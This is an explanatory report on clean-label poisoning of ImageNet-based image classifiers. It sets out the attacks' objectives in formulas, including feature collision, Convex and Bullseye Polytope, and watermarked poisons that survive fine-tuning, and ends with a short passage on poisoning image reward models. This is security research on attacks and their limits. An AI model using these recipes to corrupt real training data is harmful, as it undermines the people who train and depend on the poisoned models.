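# Clean-label poisoning of ImageNet-trained vision models and its effect on learned features

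## What a clean-label poison is and how image models use features

Clean-label poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model's training data. The attacker alters some training images so slightly that a person would still agree with their labels, and a model trained on the resulting dataset then makes errors the attacker wanted. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are programs that assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. Many of the experiments trained models on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, or used networks already trained on it.

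Early papers disagreed about the size of the threat. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) cited a survey in which companies ranked data poisoning as the most serious attack on machine-learning systems, and judged the danger credible even for large models. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) argued that researchers had not tested the methods in consistent or realistic settings, and that results varied widely with the details of the test. Assessing these views requires knowing what an attacker alters, what the victim trains, and which part of the network changes as a result.

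### ImageNet and the networks trained on it

The full ImageNet held about 14.2 million images in 2014, but experiments on classifiers mostly use a subset that the organisers of an annual recognition contest fixed in 2012. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that this subset has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, with 732 to 1,300 per class, plus 50,000 images for validation and 100,000 for testing. Some classes are very similar to each other, such as the 120 breeds of dog.

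ImageNet's builders collected candidate photographs by typing class names into image search engines. They paid crowd workers to confirm that each one showed the named object, and kept the photographs that won a convincing majority of votes. When they rechecked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels, an accuracy of about 99.7%. That figure measures only whether a label matches what a person sees in the picture, and a clean-label poison also has a label that matches.

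A classifier passes an image's pixel values through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called features, from the output of the layer below, using weights that training adjusts. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, describe how features go from general to specific. First-layer features respond to edges and blobs of colour, almost regardless of the training data, while each of the last layer's outputs stands for one class. To measure how general the layers in between are, they split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the lower layers of one network into a new one, held them fixed, and trained the remaining layers on the other half of the classes. Copying the first two layers barely reduced accuracy. Copying four or more reduced it more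 clearly, partly because the higher features suited the original classes and partly because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other in ways that the new upper layers could not relearn alone.

All the layers before the last make up the feature extractor, which turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$. In InceptionV3, a Google network trained on ImageNet, the list has 2,048 numbers. Each list is a point in the feature space, which has one dimension per number. In a well-trained network, similar images lie close together in this space.

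The last layer is much simpler. For each class $c$ it stores a list of weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ and computes the score $w_c \cdot f(x) + b_c$. The model predicts the class with the highest score. The points in feature space where two classes have equal scores form a flat surface, the decision boundary between them. Because these boundaries are flat, the extractor has to place otters in one region and labradors in another. Flat boundaries also mean that two images at nearly the same point in feature space will nearly always get the same class, however different they look to a person, and much of clean-label poisoning relies on this.

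### Frozen, fine-tuned and from scratch

Few people who need a classifier have a million labelled photographs. A large network trained on only a few hundred pictures of each of two classes would probably fit those pictures but fail on new ones, so people usually reuse the features of a network that somebody else has trained on ImageNet. These features are useful for other tasks because edges, textures and many object parts recur in almost any set of photographs.

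There are three ways to proceed:

- **Frozen:** the user keeps the extractor exactly as it came and trains only a new last layer.
- **Fine-tuned:** the user starts from the pretrained weights but lets training adjust all the layers.
- **From scratch:** the user starts from random weights and trains everything on the new data.

Yosinski and colleagues say the choice between freezing and fine-tuning pretrained layers depends on the amount of data. Freezing guards against overfitting when the dataset is small and the network is large. With more data, fine-tuning can improve the result, and with a very large dataset there is less need to reuse features at all. Even so, they found that starting from pretrained layers and fine-tuning them made networks 1.6% more accurate on average than training only on the second dataset, which had about 645,000 images.

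Papers on poisoning use inconsistent names for training regimes. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, uses "fine-tuning" when the feature extractor stays unchanged, which this report calls the frozen regime. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses "end-to-end training" for an experiment that began from pretrained weights, which this report calls fine-tuning. Two papers' success rates may therefore come from different regimes even when the papers use the same name, or from the same regime when the names differ.

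Reuse also helps the attacker. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that most people who reuse a network start from the standard public models that ship with software libraries, which an attacker can also download.

### What makes a poison clean-label

The crudest way to make a network misclassify a particular photograph is to add that photograph to the training set with the wrong label. The network will probably memorise the false label, because deep networks can fit almost any training data. However, this requires control over the labels, and anyone who checks the picture against its label can spot the error. In a clean-label attack, the labels stay correct. The attacker makes only small changes to the pixels, so experts or an automatic procedure can assign the labels afterwards.

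Geiping and colleagues give the example of a security system that classifies images of luggage. An attacker wants the system to pass one particular bag as safe and can alter a small fraction of the training images. A human inspector checks the whole training set and finds no wrong labels. The system does well on its validation images, goes into service, and works normally until that bag arrives.

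To make an adversarial example, an attacker alters the image that a finished model is about to classify, without changing the model. A poisoner instead changes the model, through its training data, and leaves the image to be misclassified unaltered. Poisoning can therefore be used where an attacker cannot alter the input at test time. Shafahi and colleagues mention a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails, which the retailer cannot rewrite, and a face-recognition system at a staffed entrance, where a guard would notice odd glasses or make-up. Their poisons are themselves adversarial examples, because a clean network would assign them to the wrong class, but the attacker adds them to the training set with their correct labels.

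Surveys commonly classify poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. A targeted attack aims to make the model misclassify one or a few chosen photographs. Each chosen photograph is a target image, the wrong class is the intended class, and the ordinary training image that the attacker alters to make a poison is the base image. A backdoor attack makes the model respond to a pattern, called the trigger, which the attacker adds to images later. The attacker needs access to those images at test time but does not have to choose them in advance. An indiscriminate attack aims to lower the model's overall accuracy.

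Indiscriminate poisoning, which lowers a model's overall accuracy, is much easier for the victim to notice than a targeted attack. The loss of accuracy shows up as soon as someone runs the validation images, whereas a targeted attack leaves those results close to normal. Indiscriminate poisoning can still be useful to someone who does not mind discovery. Goldblum and colleagues describe its use in releasing a dataset in a form that competitors cannot use to train a good model.

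The usual measure for targeted attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the victim's model outputs the intended class. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) counts only these cases as successes, so an attack meant to make the model classify a parrot as a dog fails if the model classifies it as a frog.

### What the attacker may change and what the attacker knows

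One limit on the attacker is the perturbation bound, written ε, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value on the scale from 0 to 255. Geiping and colleagues allow values up to 16 and report their main ImageNet results at 8, about 3% of the scale. Researchers use the bound as a proxy for whether a person would notice the change, because they don't have people check every poison. Papers apply it differently. Huang and colleagues combine a bound of 8 with a separately limited colour shift, while the main method of Shafahi and colleagues sets no hard limit per pixel and instead penalises the total distance from the base image. The same ε in two papers is therefore weak evidence that their poisons are equally hard to see.

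The other limit is the poison budget, the share or number of training images that the attacker may alter. Targeted attacks typically use budgets under 1%. In ImageNet, 0.1% is about 1,280 images, and no class has more than 1,300. Geiping and colleagues draw all their poisons from the intended class, so at this budget the attacker would alter nearly every training image in that class, which might be a single breed of dog.

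The victim is whoever trains on the poisoned data, and by extension the resulting model. The attacker usually cannot see that model, so they design the poisons on their own model, called the surrogate, and hope the poisons also work on the victim's. Researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything about the victim, grey-box when the attacker knows part of it, and black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing. They apply these grades loosely. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the architecture, the weights and the training data, and lists Shafahi and colleagues' attack as an example, yet that attack assumes no knowledge of the training data. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (Qiu, 2022) found no attack in its comparison that worked only in the black-box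 setting, and most black-box scenarios needed a surrogate.

Poisoning papers differ in what they assume the attacker knows. Shafahi and colleagues give the attacker the network and its weights, which is reasonable if the victim uses a public ImageNet model and keeps its weights frozen. Geiping and colleagues' basic scenario is harder. Their attacker knows the architecture, but not the victim's random starting weights, the order of the training images, or the random crops and flips the victim applies to them.

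### Poisoning as a two-level problem

With these pieces in place one can state exactly what a targeted attacker is trying to do. The attacker looks for small image changes such that, once the victim has trained on the changed images in the ordinary way, the finished model puts the target image in the intended class. In the notation of Geiping and colleagues, for a single target:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^{t},\theta(\Delta)),\,y^{\mathrm{adv}}\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

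Here $F$ is the network and $\theta$ its weights. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the network's output departs from a given label. The training images are $x_i$, with correct labels $y_i$, and $\Delta_i$ is the change to image $i$. Each pixel value changes by at most ε in the images within the budget, and all other images stay the same. The target image is $x^{t}$ and the intended class is $y^{\mathrm{adv}}$.

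The right-hand side of the formula is the victim's problem, which is ordinary training, and the left-hand side is the attacker's. The attacker can influence $\theta$ only through the victim's training. The target image does not appear on the right-hand side, so the victim never trains on it. The only false label in the formula is the one the attacker wants the trained model to give the target.

Researchers have solved this problem directly for simple models such as the support vector machine, an older type of classifier. Its training problem has a well-behaved solution, and one can calculate how that solution shifts when a training point moves. To improve $\Delta$ against a deep network, the attacker would need to know how a small change to one pixel alters the final weights, and that effect runs through every update the victim makes. Huang and colleagues put the number of updates at roughly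 100,000 in their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes. Tracing the effect through all of them takes too much memory and computation, and numerical errors grow with each step. One group that tried a shortened version in 2017 concluded that neural networks resist poisoning better than other learning algorithms do, though later attacks suggest that this conclusion was premature.

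More computing power would not entirely remove the difficulty, because an exact solution would fit only one training run, with one set of starting weights and one order of images, and the attacker can't know which run the victim will make. Huang and colleagues found that poisons designed on a single surrogate network fitted that network at that point in its training and did not work on freshly initialised ones. An approximate solution that works across many runs is therefore more useful to an attacker.

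So practical attacks replace the two-level problem with an easier one. Feature collision moves a base image close to the target image in feature space. It treats the feature extractor as fixed, so it largely avoids having to predict how training will change the extractor. Gradient matching tries to make the poisons push the weights in the same direction as training on a mislabelled target would.

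### Two meanings of corrupted features

Saying that a poison "corrupts feature extraction" can mean that it exploits a flaw in the extractor without changing the extractor's weights. This is the only possibility when the extractor is frozen. The pretrained network already maps some image that looks like a dog to nearly the same point in feature space as a particular fish. The attacker finds such an image and adds it to the training set, labelled "dog". Training the new last layer then moves its boundary so that the "dog" region includes that point and the nearby fish.

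The phrase can also mean that training on the poisons changes what the extractor computes. This is possible only when the victim adjusts the earlier layers, by fine-tuning or by training from scratch. In that case, unlike with a frozen extractor, the model can learn features that tell the poison and the target apart, which removes the flaw the attack depends on. Huang and colleagues therefore describe feature collision as failing when the victim trains from scratch.

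The two cases also need different repairs. If the extractor was frozen, removing the poisons and retraining the last layer undoes the attack, although another attacker could still exploit the same flaw. If the extractor's weights have changed, the damage is in those weights, and retraining the last layer may not remove it.

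## One poisoned photograph against a frozen ImageNet network

Clean-label poisoning is easiest to analyze when the feature extractor is frozen, because the attack can work only by moving the decision boundary. Shafahi and colleagues gave the standard demonstration by attacking a classifier that distinguished dogs from fish using features learned on ImageNet. They took the task from an earlier paper, whose attack succeeded a little over half the time with a single altered image.

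### The first attack on the dog-and-fish classifier

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) trained a classifier to distinguish dogs from fish, using 900 ImageNet photographs of each. They trained a new last layer for InceptionV3 and kept all the other layers frozen. The classifier labeled 591 of 600 test images correctly.

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how much the loss on one test image would change if a single training example changed slightly, without retraining the model for each change. Koh and Liang used this estimate in an attack. They worked out which small pixel changes to a training image would most raise the loss on a chosen test image, made those changes, retrained the last layer and repeated the process.

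When each of the 591 test images was targeted separately, altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction on 335 of them (57%). Altering two training images flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. A single altered image could also work against several targets at once. One changed the prediction on 16 of 30 photographs of Koh's dog.

The pixel changes were so small that each altered image still rounded to the same 8-bit values as the original. An ordinary 8-bit image file stores only those rounded values, so saving the poison in one would erase the attack. The attack is best read as a proof of concept, which is how Koh and Liang presented it. The altered images moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when both were measured in pixel space, but by roughly 100% when both were measured in feature space.

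### Feature collision

An attacker who uses influence functions has to know the victim's training data. Shafahi and colleagues dropped that requirement. Their attacker needs only a copy of the extractor $f$, a target image $t$ and a base image $b$ from the intended class, and looks for the poison

$$p=\arg\min_{x}\;\|f(x)-f(t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2 .$$

The first term is the squared distance between the candidate image and the target in feature space. It is zero when their features are identical, and this collision gives the method its name. The second term is the squared pixel distance between the candidate and the base image. It keeps the poison looking like the base image, so that a person will give it the base image's label. The second term is weighted by $\beta$, so a large $\beta$ keeps the poison very close to the base image, while a small one may let it look odd.

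Both terms can be small at once because the extractor is a highly non-linear function. Many pixel changes, each too small to see, can add up through its layers to a large shift in feature space.

The formula has no term for the victim's training. The attacker assumes that the last layer will learn the poison's label and that the decision boundary will put the target on the same side as the poison. Because the target has no label in the training set, training does not directly push the boundary to separate the two.

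### 1,099 targets, one poison each

Shafahi and colleagues used the same network and the same two classes, again with 900 training photographs of each. They removed from the test set any photograph that also appeared in the training set, since a duplicate would have made the attack trivial. That left 698 dogs and 401 fish. Each of these 1,099 photographs served once as the target. Each time, they built one poison, added it to the 1,800 clean images and trained a new last layer from random weights. They stopped altering a poison once it was within 3 units of the target in feature space, which was the smallest distance between any two training images, or after a fixed number of steps.

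All 1,099 attacks succeeded. The poisoned classifiers put the target in the intended class with a median confidence of 99.6%. Test accuracy was 99.5% without poisoning, which lowered it by 0.2% on average and 0.4% at most.

The extractor never changed, so the target's 2,048 features kept the same values. To measure how far the decision boundary had moved, the authors compared the last layer's weights after training with and without the poison. The two sets of weights pointed in directions 23 degrees apart on average, a difference caused by a single image among 1,801. Most of the change came during the first pass through the training data, and the authors took this as a sign that the attack would work even with poorly chosen training settings.

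The comparison between 100% and 57% somewhat overstates feature collision's advantage. Koh and Liang altered an image already in the training set, whereas Shafahi and colleagues added a new one, and the pixel limits also differed. In a supplementary experiment, Shafahi and colleagues replaced the penalty on pixel distance with a perturbation bound of 2 out of 255, which they described as the limit in the earlier paper, and again reached 100%. That bound is strict but still looser than requiring the altered image to keep the same 8-bit values.

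### The boundary in two dimensions

A small example shows how one point can turn a boundary so far with so little effect on the other images. Suppose the extractor produced only two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, for each image. All the training dogs lie at $(-2,0)$, all the training fish at $(2,0)$, and the target, an unusual fish, at $(1,3)$. The boundary with the widest margin between the two classes is the vertical line $x_1=0$. The target is one unit to the right of this line, on the fish side.

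The attacker now adds a poison at $(1,2.8)$ with the label "dog". The vertical line would put it among the fish, so the boundary has to move. The new widest-margin boundary is the line

$$2.8\,x_1-3\,x_2=0,$$

with dogs where the left-hand side is negative. The training dogs and the poison both score $-5.6$ and the training fish score $5.6$, so every training image gets the label it carries. The weights used to point along $(1,0)$ and now point along $(2.8,-3)$, a turn of about 47 degrees. The target scores $2.8-9=-6.2$. It has become a dog, and it lies even deeper in dog territory than the poison.

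The clean images could not prevent this turn because they did not differ in $x_2$. The boundary could tilt and still separate them along $x_1$, so the poison determined how it tilted. The only downside was a narrower margin, down from 2 units to about 1.4. In the real network, Koh and Liang similarly noticed that their attack moved the training image in a direction in which the training data varied little, and that the last layer overfitted in that direction. A space of 2,048 dimensions probably has many such directions, which would explain how a turn of 23 degrees could reduce accuracy by only 0.2%.

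The attack in this example fails if we add one more clean training fish at $(1,3.1)$, closer to the target than the poison is. The widest-margin boundary becomes $3.1\,x_1+x_2=6.05$, and points scoring above 6.05 are classified as fish. The poison scores 5.9 and is classified as a dog, matching its training label, but the target scores 6.1 and is classified as a fish again. The attack can therefore fail even when the classifier fits every training label, including the poison's, if clean images of the target's true class surround the target.

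### Why 100% should not be expected elsewhere

Shafahi and colleagues warned that an attacker cannot generally expect to succeed every time. In their experiment, however, the last layer had 2,048 weights to separate the two classes and only 1,801 training images to fit. Each image places one condition on the weights, and a system with more unknowns than conditions normally has a solution. As long as no image appeared twice with different labels, the last layer could therefore fit every image, including the poison.

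They also tried a task with three classes, adding 900 cats. Accuracy on clean test images was 96.4%, and the attack succeeded on all 100 randomly chosen targets. The training set had about 2,700 images, more than the 2,048 features. They still expected a perfect fit, because the three classes together have three times 2,048 weights. This count is weak support, because each class computes its score from only 2,048 weights, and the correct class must score highest for every image. By the same count, a last layer for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would have about 2.05 million weights against 1.28 million training images, yet with 2,048 features per image it could not fit every possible labelling of them. The experiment is better evidence, since the last layer did fit all its training images and the attack worked with somewhat more images than features.

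With a much larger training set, the last layer might no longer be able to fit every image, and training could then leave the poison misclassified if fitting it raised the loss on other images too much. More clean images would also lie near the target, as the extra fish did in the example. Koh and Liang expected attacks to become harder for this kind of reason as the number of training examples grew. The two-class experiments used only one training set size, so they cannot show how quickly the success rate would fall.

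The number of features also depends on the network, and people still freeze large pretrained networks today. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) describes a chest X-ray classifier built on a frozen DINOv3-7B, which outputs 4,096 features per image. Its trained part had several layers and about 2.1 million weights, so it had far more freedom to fit a stray example than the last layer in the dog-and-fish task. Other popular networks output fewer features. *The Geometry of Saturation* (2026) used a frozen version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, that outputs 512 features, and a small version of DINOv2, trained without class labels, that outputs 384. A plain last layer on either one would have fewer features than the 1,801 images of the dog-and-fish task, so a perfect fit would no longer be guaranteed, though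 the attack might still work.

### Surrounding the target

Feature collision also relies on the attacker knowing the feature extractor exactly. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) found in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that collision works much less well when the attacker has to work from surrogate networks. Two networks trained on the same photographs arrange them differently in feature space, so a poison that collides with the target on the surrogate may land far from it on the victim.

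One remedy is to make the poison collide with the target on many surrogates at once. This is hard to do with one image, because every feature in every network has to match, and the optimisation tends to add visible parts of the target to the poison. Zhu and colleagues show this with photographs from WebVision, a collection that uses the same classes as ImageNet. They altered pictures of hooks to attack a picture of a fish. One of the collision poisons showed a fish's tail, and another showed almost a whole fish. A human checker would probably notice, and the images would then no longer count as clean-label.

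Zhu and colleagues' own method, Convex Polytope, surrounds the target with several poisons in feature space, none of which has to match it. The last layer of a network is a linear classifier, and the region of feature space that such a classifier assigns to one class has flat sides and no dents. If several points lie inside the region, so does every weighted average of them, where the weights are not negative and add up to one. These averages form the points' convex hull, which is a line segment for two points and a triangle for three. A linear classifier that puts all the poisons in the intended class therefore also puts the target there if the target lies inside their hull. Zhu and colleagues proved that if the target lies outside the hull, some linear classifier puts all the poisons in the intended class and leaves the target out.

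In the two-dimensional example, the attacker could place two dog-labelled poisons at $(-1,3)$ and $(3,3)$, with the target $(1,3)$ halfway between them. Any straight line that puts both poisons on the dog side also puts the target there, even though each poison is 2 units from the target, ten times as far as the single poison was.

Let $f_1,\dots,f_m$ be the extractors of $m$ surrogates, and let $x_1,\dots,x_k$ be $k$ poisons made from base images $b_1,\dots,b_k$. Convex Polytope solves

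$$\min_{\{x_j\},\{c_{ij}\}}\;\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|f_i(t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{ij}\,f_i(x_j)\big\|^2}{\|f_i(t)\|^2}$$

where, for each surrogate $i$, the weights $c_{ij}$ are not negative and add up to one, and no pixel of $x_j$ differs from $b_j$ by more than ε. The numerator measures how far the target lies from a weighted average of the poisons. Dividing by the size of the target's own features stops any surrogate with large feature values from dominating the sum. The weights may differ from one surrogate to the next, so the poisons do not have to keep the same arrangement around the target in every network.

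Suppose the attack on some victim still works when the target is off by a distance $\rho$. A collision poison then has to land within $\rho$ of the target. With Convex Polytope, the target only has to lie within $\rho$ of any point of the hull, which is a larger region. This tolerance probably matters more than the proof, because the target will almost never lie exactly inside the hull on a network the attacker has not seen. Zhu and colleagues used five poisons, whose hull has at most four dimensions, in a space with hundreds.

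Zhu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10. Each victim had a frozen feature extractor trained on 48,000 images and a new last layer trained on 500 images, five of which were poisons. Each attack tried to get one particular frog classified as a ship, and they repeated the test with 50 different frogs. They used 18 surrogates covering six network designs and tested the poisons on eight victims. Six victims shared those designs but had different random starting weights, and two had designs the surrogates did not include. Collision's success rate never exceeded 50% on any victim, while Convex Polytope's came close to 50% or exceeded it on most of them. When the victims fine-tuned all their layers, poisons designed only for the last layer's features almost always failed. Applying the objective to several layers at once brought success rates back above 60% on victims with designs the surrogates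 included.

Two conditions favoured the attacker. The authors chose training settings that made the victims overfit their 500 images, and they set ε at 0.1 of the pixel scale, or about 25 out of 255. That is more than twelve times the bound of 2 that sufficed on the known ImageNet network.

### Centring the target

Convex Polytope stops improving once the target is inside the hull, because the error is zero everywhere inside. In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) found that the target tends to stay near the edge, where a small difference between surrogate and victim can put it outside. In the two-dimensional example, poisons at $(0.9,3)$ and $(4.9,3)$ would satisfy Convex Polytope as well as the earlier pair did, but moving the target just over 0.1 to the left would put it outside.

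Bullseye Polytope fixes all the weights at $1/k$:

$$\min_{\{x_j\}}\;\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|f_i(t)-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}f_i(x_j)\big\|^2}{\|f_i(t)\|^2}$$

with the same limit on pixel changes. The error now reaches zero only when the target lies at the average of the poisons, so the optimisation keeps pulling it towards the middle. The attacker also no longer has to search for weights, which took up most of the computing time. With 18 surrogates and five poisons, a full run of Convex Polytope took 1,002 minutes, and Bullseye Polytope took 47.

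To test whether centring was the reason fixing the weights helped, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine other sets of fixed weights, ranging from very unequal to nearly equal. The results support centring as the explanation, since success generally rose as the weights became more equal, most clearly on victim models whose design the attacker had not used.

Bullseye Polytope improved modestly on Convex Polytope when the victim's feature extractor was frozen. On CIFAR-10, with five poisons among 500 training images and shortened runs, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 42.5% of attempts and Convex Polytope in 37.25%, averaged over eight victim models. These attempts aimed to make the models classify frogs as ships. Across all 90 pairs of classes, a refined version of Bullseye Polytope averaged 40.8%, compared with 47.25% for frogs and ships. The gain was larger when the victims fine-tuned all their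 layers, with the refined version beating Convex Polytope by 26.75 percentage points on average.

The attacker's knowledge of the victim's pretraining mattered more than centring. In the main experiments, the surrogates were trained on the same images as the victims' extractors. When the two sets of images did not overlap, the success rates of both attacks fell to between 20% and 25%, and centring hardly helped. If the victim uses an ImageNet network, an attacker can train surrogates on the same images fairly easily because ImageNet is public, but an extractor trained on private photographs would be harder to imitate.

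Aghakhani and colleagues also found that individual attacks failed mainly because the victim's training set held clean images of the target's own class close to the target, as in the example with the extra fish. Raising the pixel limit did not fix this. In most of these cases the victim even assigned some of the poisons to the target's true class, although it had trained on them with their correct labels. The two-dimensional example shows how that can happen. With dog-labelled poisons at $(-1,3)$ and $(3,3)$ and a clean fish at $(1,3.1)$, no straight line can satisfy all the labels. If the trained classifier gets one of the poisons wrong, the target no longer has to be classified as a dog.

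All these attacks target one photograph, but an attacker may want to target an object that will be photographed again from other angles. Aghakhani and colleagues replaced the target's features with the average over several photographs of the same car. Using five views instead of one raised the success rate on views the attacker had not used by more than 16 percentage points, to nearly 50%, without adding poisons. The attack still targeted only one object, and the extractor was again frozen.

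### Recent evidence

In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested a method of cleaning training data against both collision and Bullseye Polytope. The attacker knew the victim's pretrained network and altered 500 CIFAR-10 images. Without any defence, collision succeeded in 15% to 35% of trials, depending on the perturbation bound, and Bullseye Polytope in 95% to 100%. Each figure rests on only 20 trials, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance, and it appeared even though the attacker knew the network. Collision's perfect success rate on dogs and fish did not carry over to this task.

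The success rate also depends on which photograph the attacker targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, argue that averaging over random targets hides how hard some of them are to poison. They froze a ResNet-18 network pretrained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and trained a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. They also trained many clean models and ranked test images by how confidently those models assigned them their true class over the course of training. Both collision and Bullseye Polytope succeeded much less often on the images with the highest confidence than on those with the lowest, even though the clean models classified all the chosen targets correctly by the end. ResNet-18 outputs 512 features, so the training images outnumbered the features by almost five to one. In the dog-and-fish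 task, where the attack succeeded on every target, the features outnumbered the images.

*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) extends feature collision from classifiers to reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of images and then guide the training of image generators. The attacker alters an image so that its features move towards those of a different image, but a person will still prefer it to its partner. In a blind test with a perturbation bound of 8, annotators preferred the altered image, as the attack requires, in 91.67% of 120 pairs. When the attacker used the other image undisguised, annotators preferred it in only 70.83%, so the attacker would need to control the labels more often.

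## How features move when every layer is retrained

When the victim trains the earlier layers as well as the last one, the features of both the poison and the target can change, and the two images may lie far apart by the end of training. *Redactor* (2022), a paper on data protection, gives this as the reason that poisons designed in feature space may not work in this setting. Shafahi and colleagues found a way to make the attack succeed more than half the time in this setting. They concluded that it then works by a different mechanism, in which the target's features move while the decision boundary stays almost still.

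### The CIFAR-10 experiment

The victim network was a small version of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, with two convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Measuring success rates meant retraining the whole network hundreds of times, so the experiment used a small network and small images. Before any poisoning, the network classified all its CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 74.5% of the test images. Training then continued from these weights for 10 epochs, or passes through the data, with the poisons added to the training set and all the layers updated.

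To follow the features, the authors plotted each image's list of about 190 features as a point on a plane. Let $\mu_{\text{int}}$ be the average feature list of the intended class, $\mu_{\text{true}}$ that of the target's true class, and $\theta$ the direction at right angles to the boundary between them. The axes of the plot are

$$u=\mu_{\text{int}}-\mu_{\text{true}},\qquad v=\theta-\frac{\theta\cdot u}{\|u\|^2}\,u .$$

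Because $\theta$ lies in this plane, the plot shows exactly how far each image is from the boundary. But it discards all other dimensions, so two points that nearly coincide in the plot may be far apart in the full feature space.

### Why one poison fails

The first experiment used a single poison, a frog image altered by feature collision to match one airplane image. The two images overlapped in the feature-space plot before retraining. Afterward, the frog lay among the other frogs, the airplane remained among the airplanes, and the decision boundary had barely moved.

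Retraining corrected a flaw in the extractor, which had responded to slight pixel changes in a frog image as if they turned the frog into an airplane. The attacker wants the poison and the target to have the same features, but training favors features that group the poison with the rest of its labelled class. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) connects this grouping to neural collapse, a known tendency of networks with almost no training error to cluster each class's final-layer features around the class average.

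Extending the two-dimensional example from the frozen case shows this. The dogs lay at $(-2,0)$, the fish at $(2,0)$, the target fish at $(1,3)$ and the dog-labelled poison at $(1,2.8)$, and the boundary was the line $x_1=0$. Suppose the lower layers could also compute a third number, $x_3$, which equals 1 for the poison and 0 for every other image. If training changes the first feature from $x_1$ to $x_1-3x_3$, the poison's first feature moves from 1 to $-2$, the same value as the dogs. The network now fits every label without moving its boundary, and the attack fails because the target's first feature stays at 1, on the fish side.

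### Why fifty overlaid poisons can succeed

Shafahi and colleagues therefore tried to stop training from finding a feature that separates the poisons from the target. They blended a faint copy of the target $t$ into each base image $b$ before applying feature collision:

$$b'=\gamma\,t+(1-\gamma)\,b .$$

They called this a watermark, mostly with an opacity $\gamma$ of 30%, and used about 50 poisons, each made from a different base image. To resist the attack, the network has to learn features that separate all 50 from the target while keeping the target in its true class. Because the base images differ a lot, the overlay is the clearest thing the poisons share, and the target contains the same pattern at full strength.

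In the extended example, this means that there is no $x_3$ that all the poisons have and the target lacks. Suppose $x_2$ instead measures the overlaid pattern, and is 0 for the clean images, 2.8 for the poisons and 3 for the target. Training can still fit the poisons' labels by changing the first feature to $x_1-x_2$, which moves the poisons from 1 to $-1.8$ and the target from 1 to $-2$. The clean images do not move and the boundary is still the line where the first feature is zero, but the target is now on the dog side.

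The real network's plots were similar, with the target moving out of its own class and in among the images of the intended class, together with the poisons. With 50 poisons, or 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the attack made the network classify birds as dogs in about 60% of 30 trials. The success rate rose as the number of poisons increased from 1 to 70, and reducing the overlay's opacity to 20% lowered it.

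A further experiment tested which parts of the attack were necessary, using one airplane that the clean network had recognised with about 70% confidence. The full attack succeeded, and most of the movement took place in the first epoch. The attack failed when all 50 poisons came from the same base image, probably because training on many altered versions of one picture teaches a network to resist such alterations. It also failed when either the overlay or the feature collision was left out. One target is too few to measure how much each part adds to the success rate, but Huang and colleagues also report that feature collision failed without the overlay when the victim fine-tuned. When they trained networks from scratch on collision poisons, feature collision failed at every poison budget.

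### Are outliers easier targets?

An airplane that lies far from the other airplanes should be easier to move into another class. To test this, Shafahi and colleagues attacked the 50 airplanes that the clean network had classified correctly with the least confidence. The attack succeeded on 70% of them, compared with 53% of randomly chosen airplanes. If the 53% comes from 30 trials, like the paper's other rates for random targets, the gap could be due to chance.

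Xu and colleagues later found a much larger difference on CIFAR-10 with another attack, gradient matching, against networks trained from scratch. They ranked the images by clean networks' results throughout training, much as in their frozen test. For airplanes, the attack succeeded in 93.83% of attempts on the lowest-ranked images and 47.28% on the highest-ranked. Shafahi and colleagues had used confidence at the end of training, but this measure did not identify the easier targets in a follow-up test, where the group that was easier to poison had slightly higher final confidence. That test covered only images with very high final confidence, so low-confidence images may still be easier to attack.

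The pattern did not hold consistently on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. With one choice of classes, gradient matching succeeded on 25% of attempts against the lowest-ranked images and 66% against the highest-ranked. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images. ImageNet has somewhat more images per class but five times as many classes, so it is unclear which result would apply there.

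### How clean is a poison with an overlay?

The overlay makes these poisons less clearly clean-label than those used against the frozen network. Where the target is white and the base image is black, a 30% overlay changes a pixel by about 76 out of 255, more than nine times the bound that Huang and colleagues set. Shafahi and colleagues expected an unsuspecting person to label the images correctly, but they did not report testing this with people. They conceded that the frog images made to attack airplanes did not always look clean and that a 50% overlay was noticeable. A faint airplane would probably be easier to spot in a full-sized ImageNet photograph than in a CIFAR-10 image, which measures only 32 by 32 pixels.

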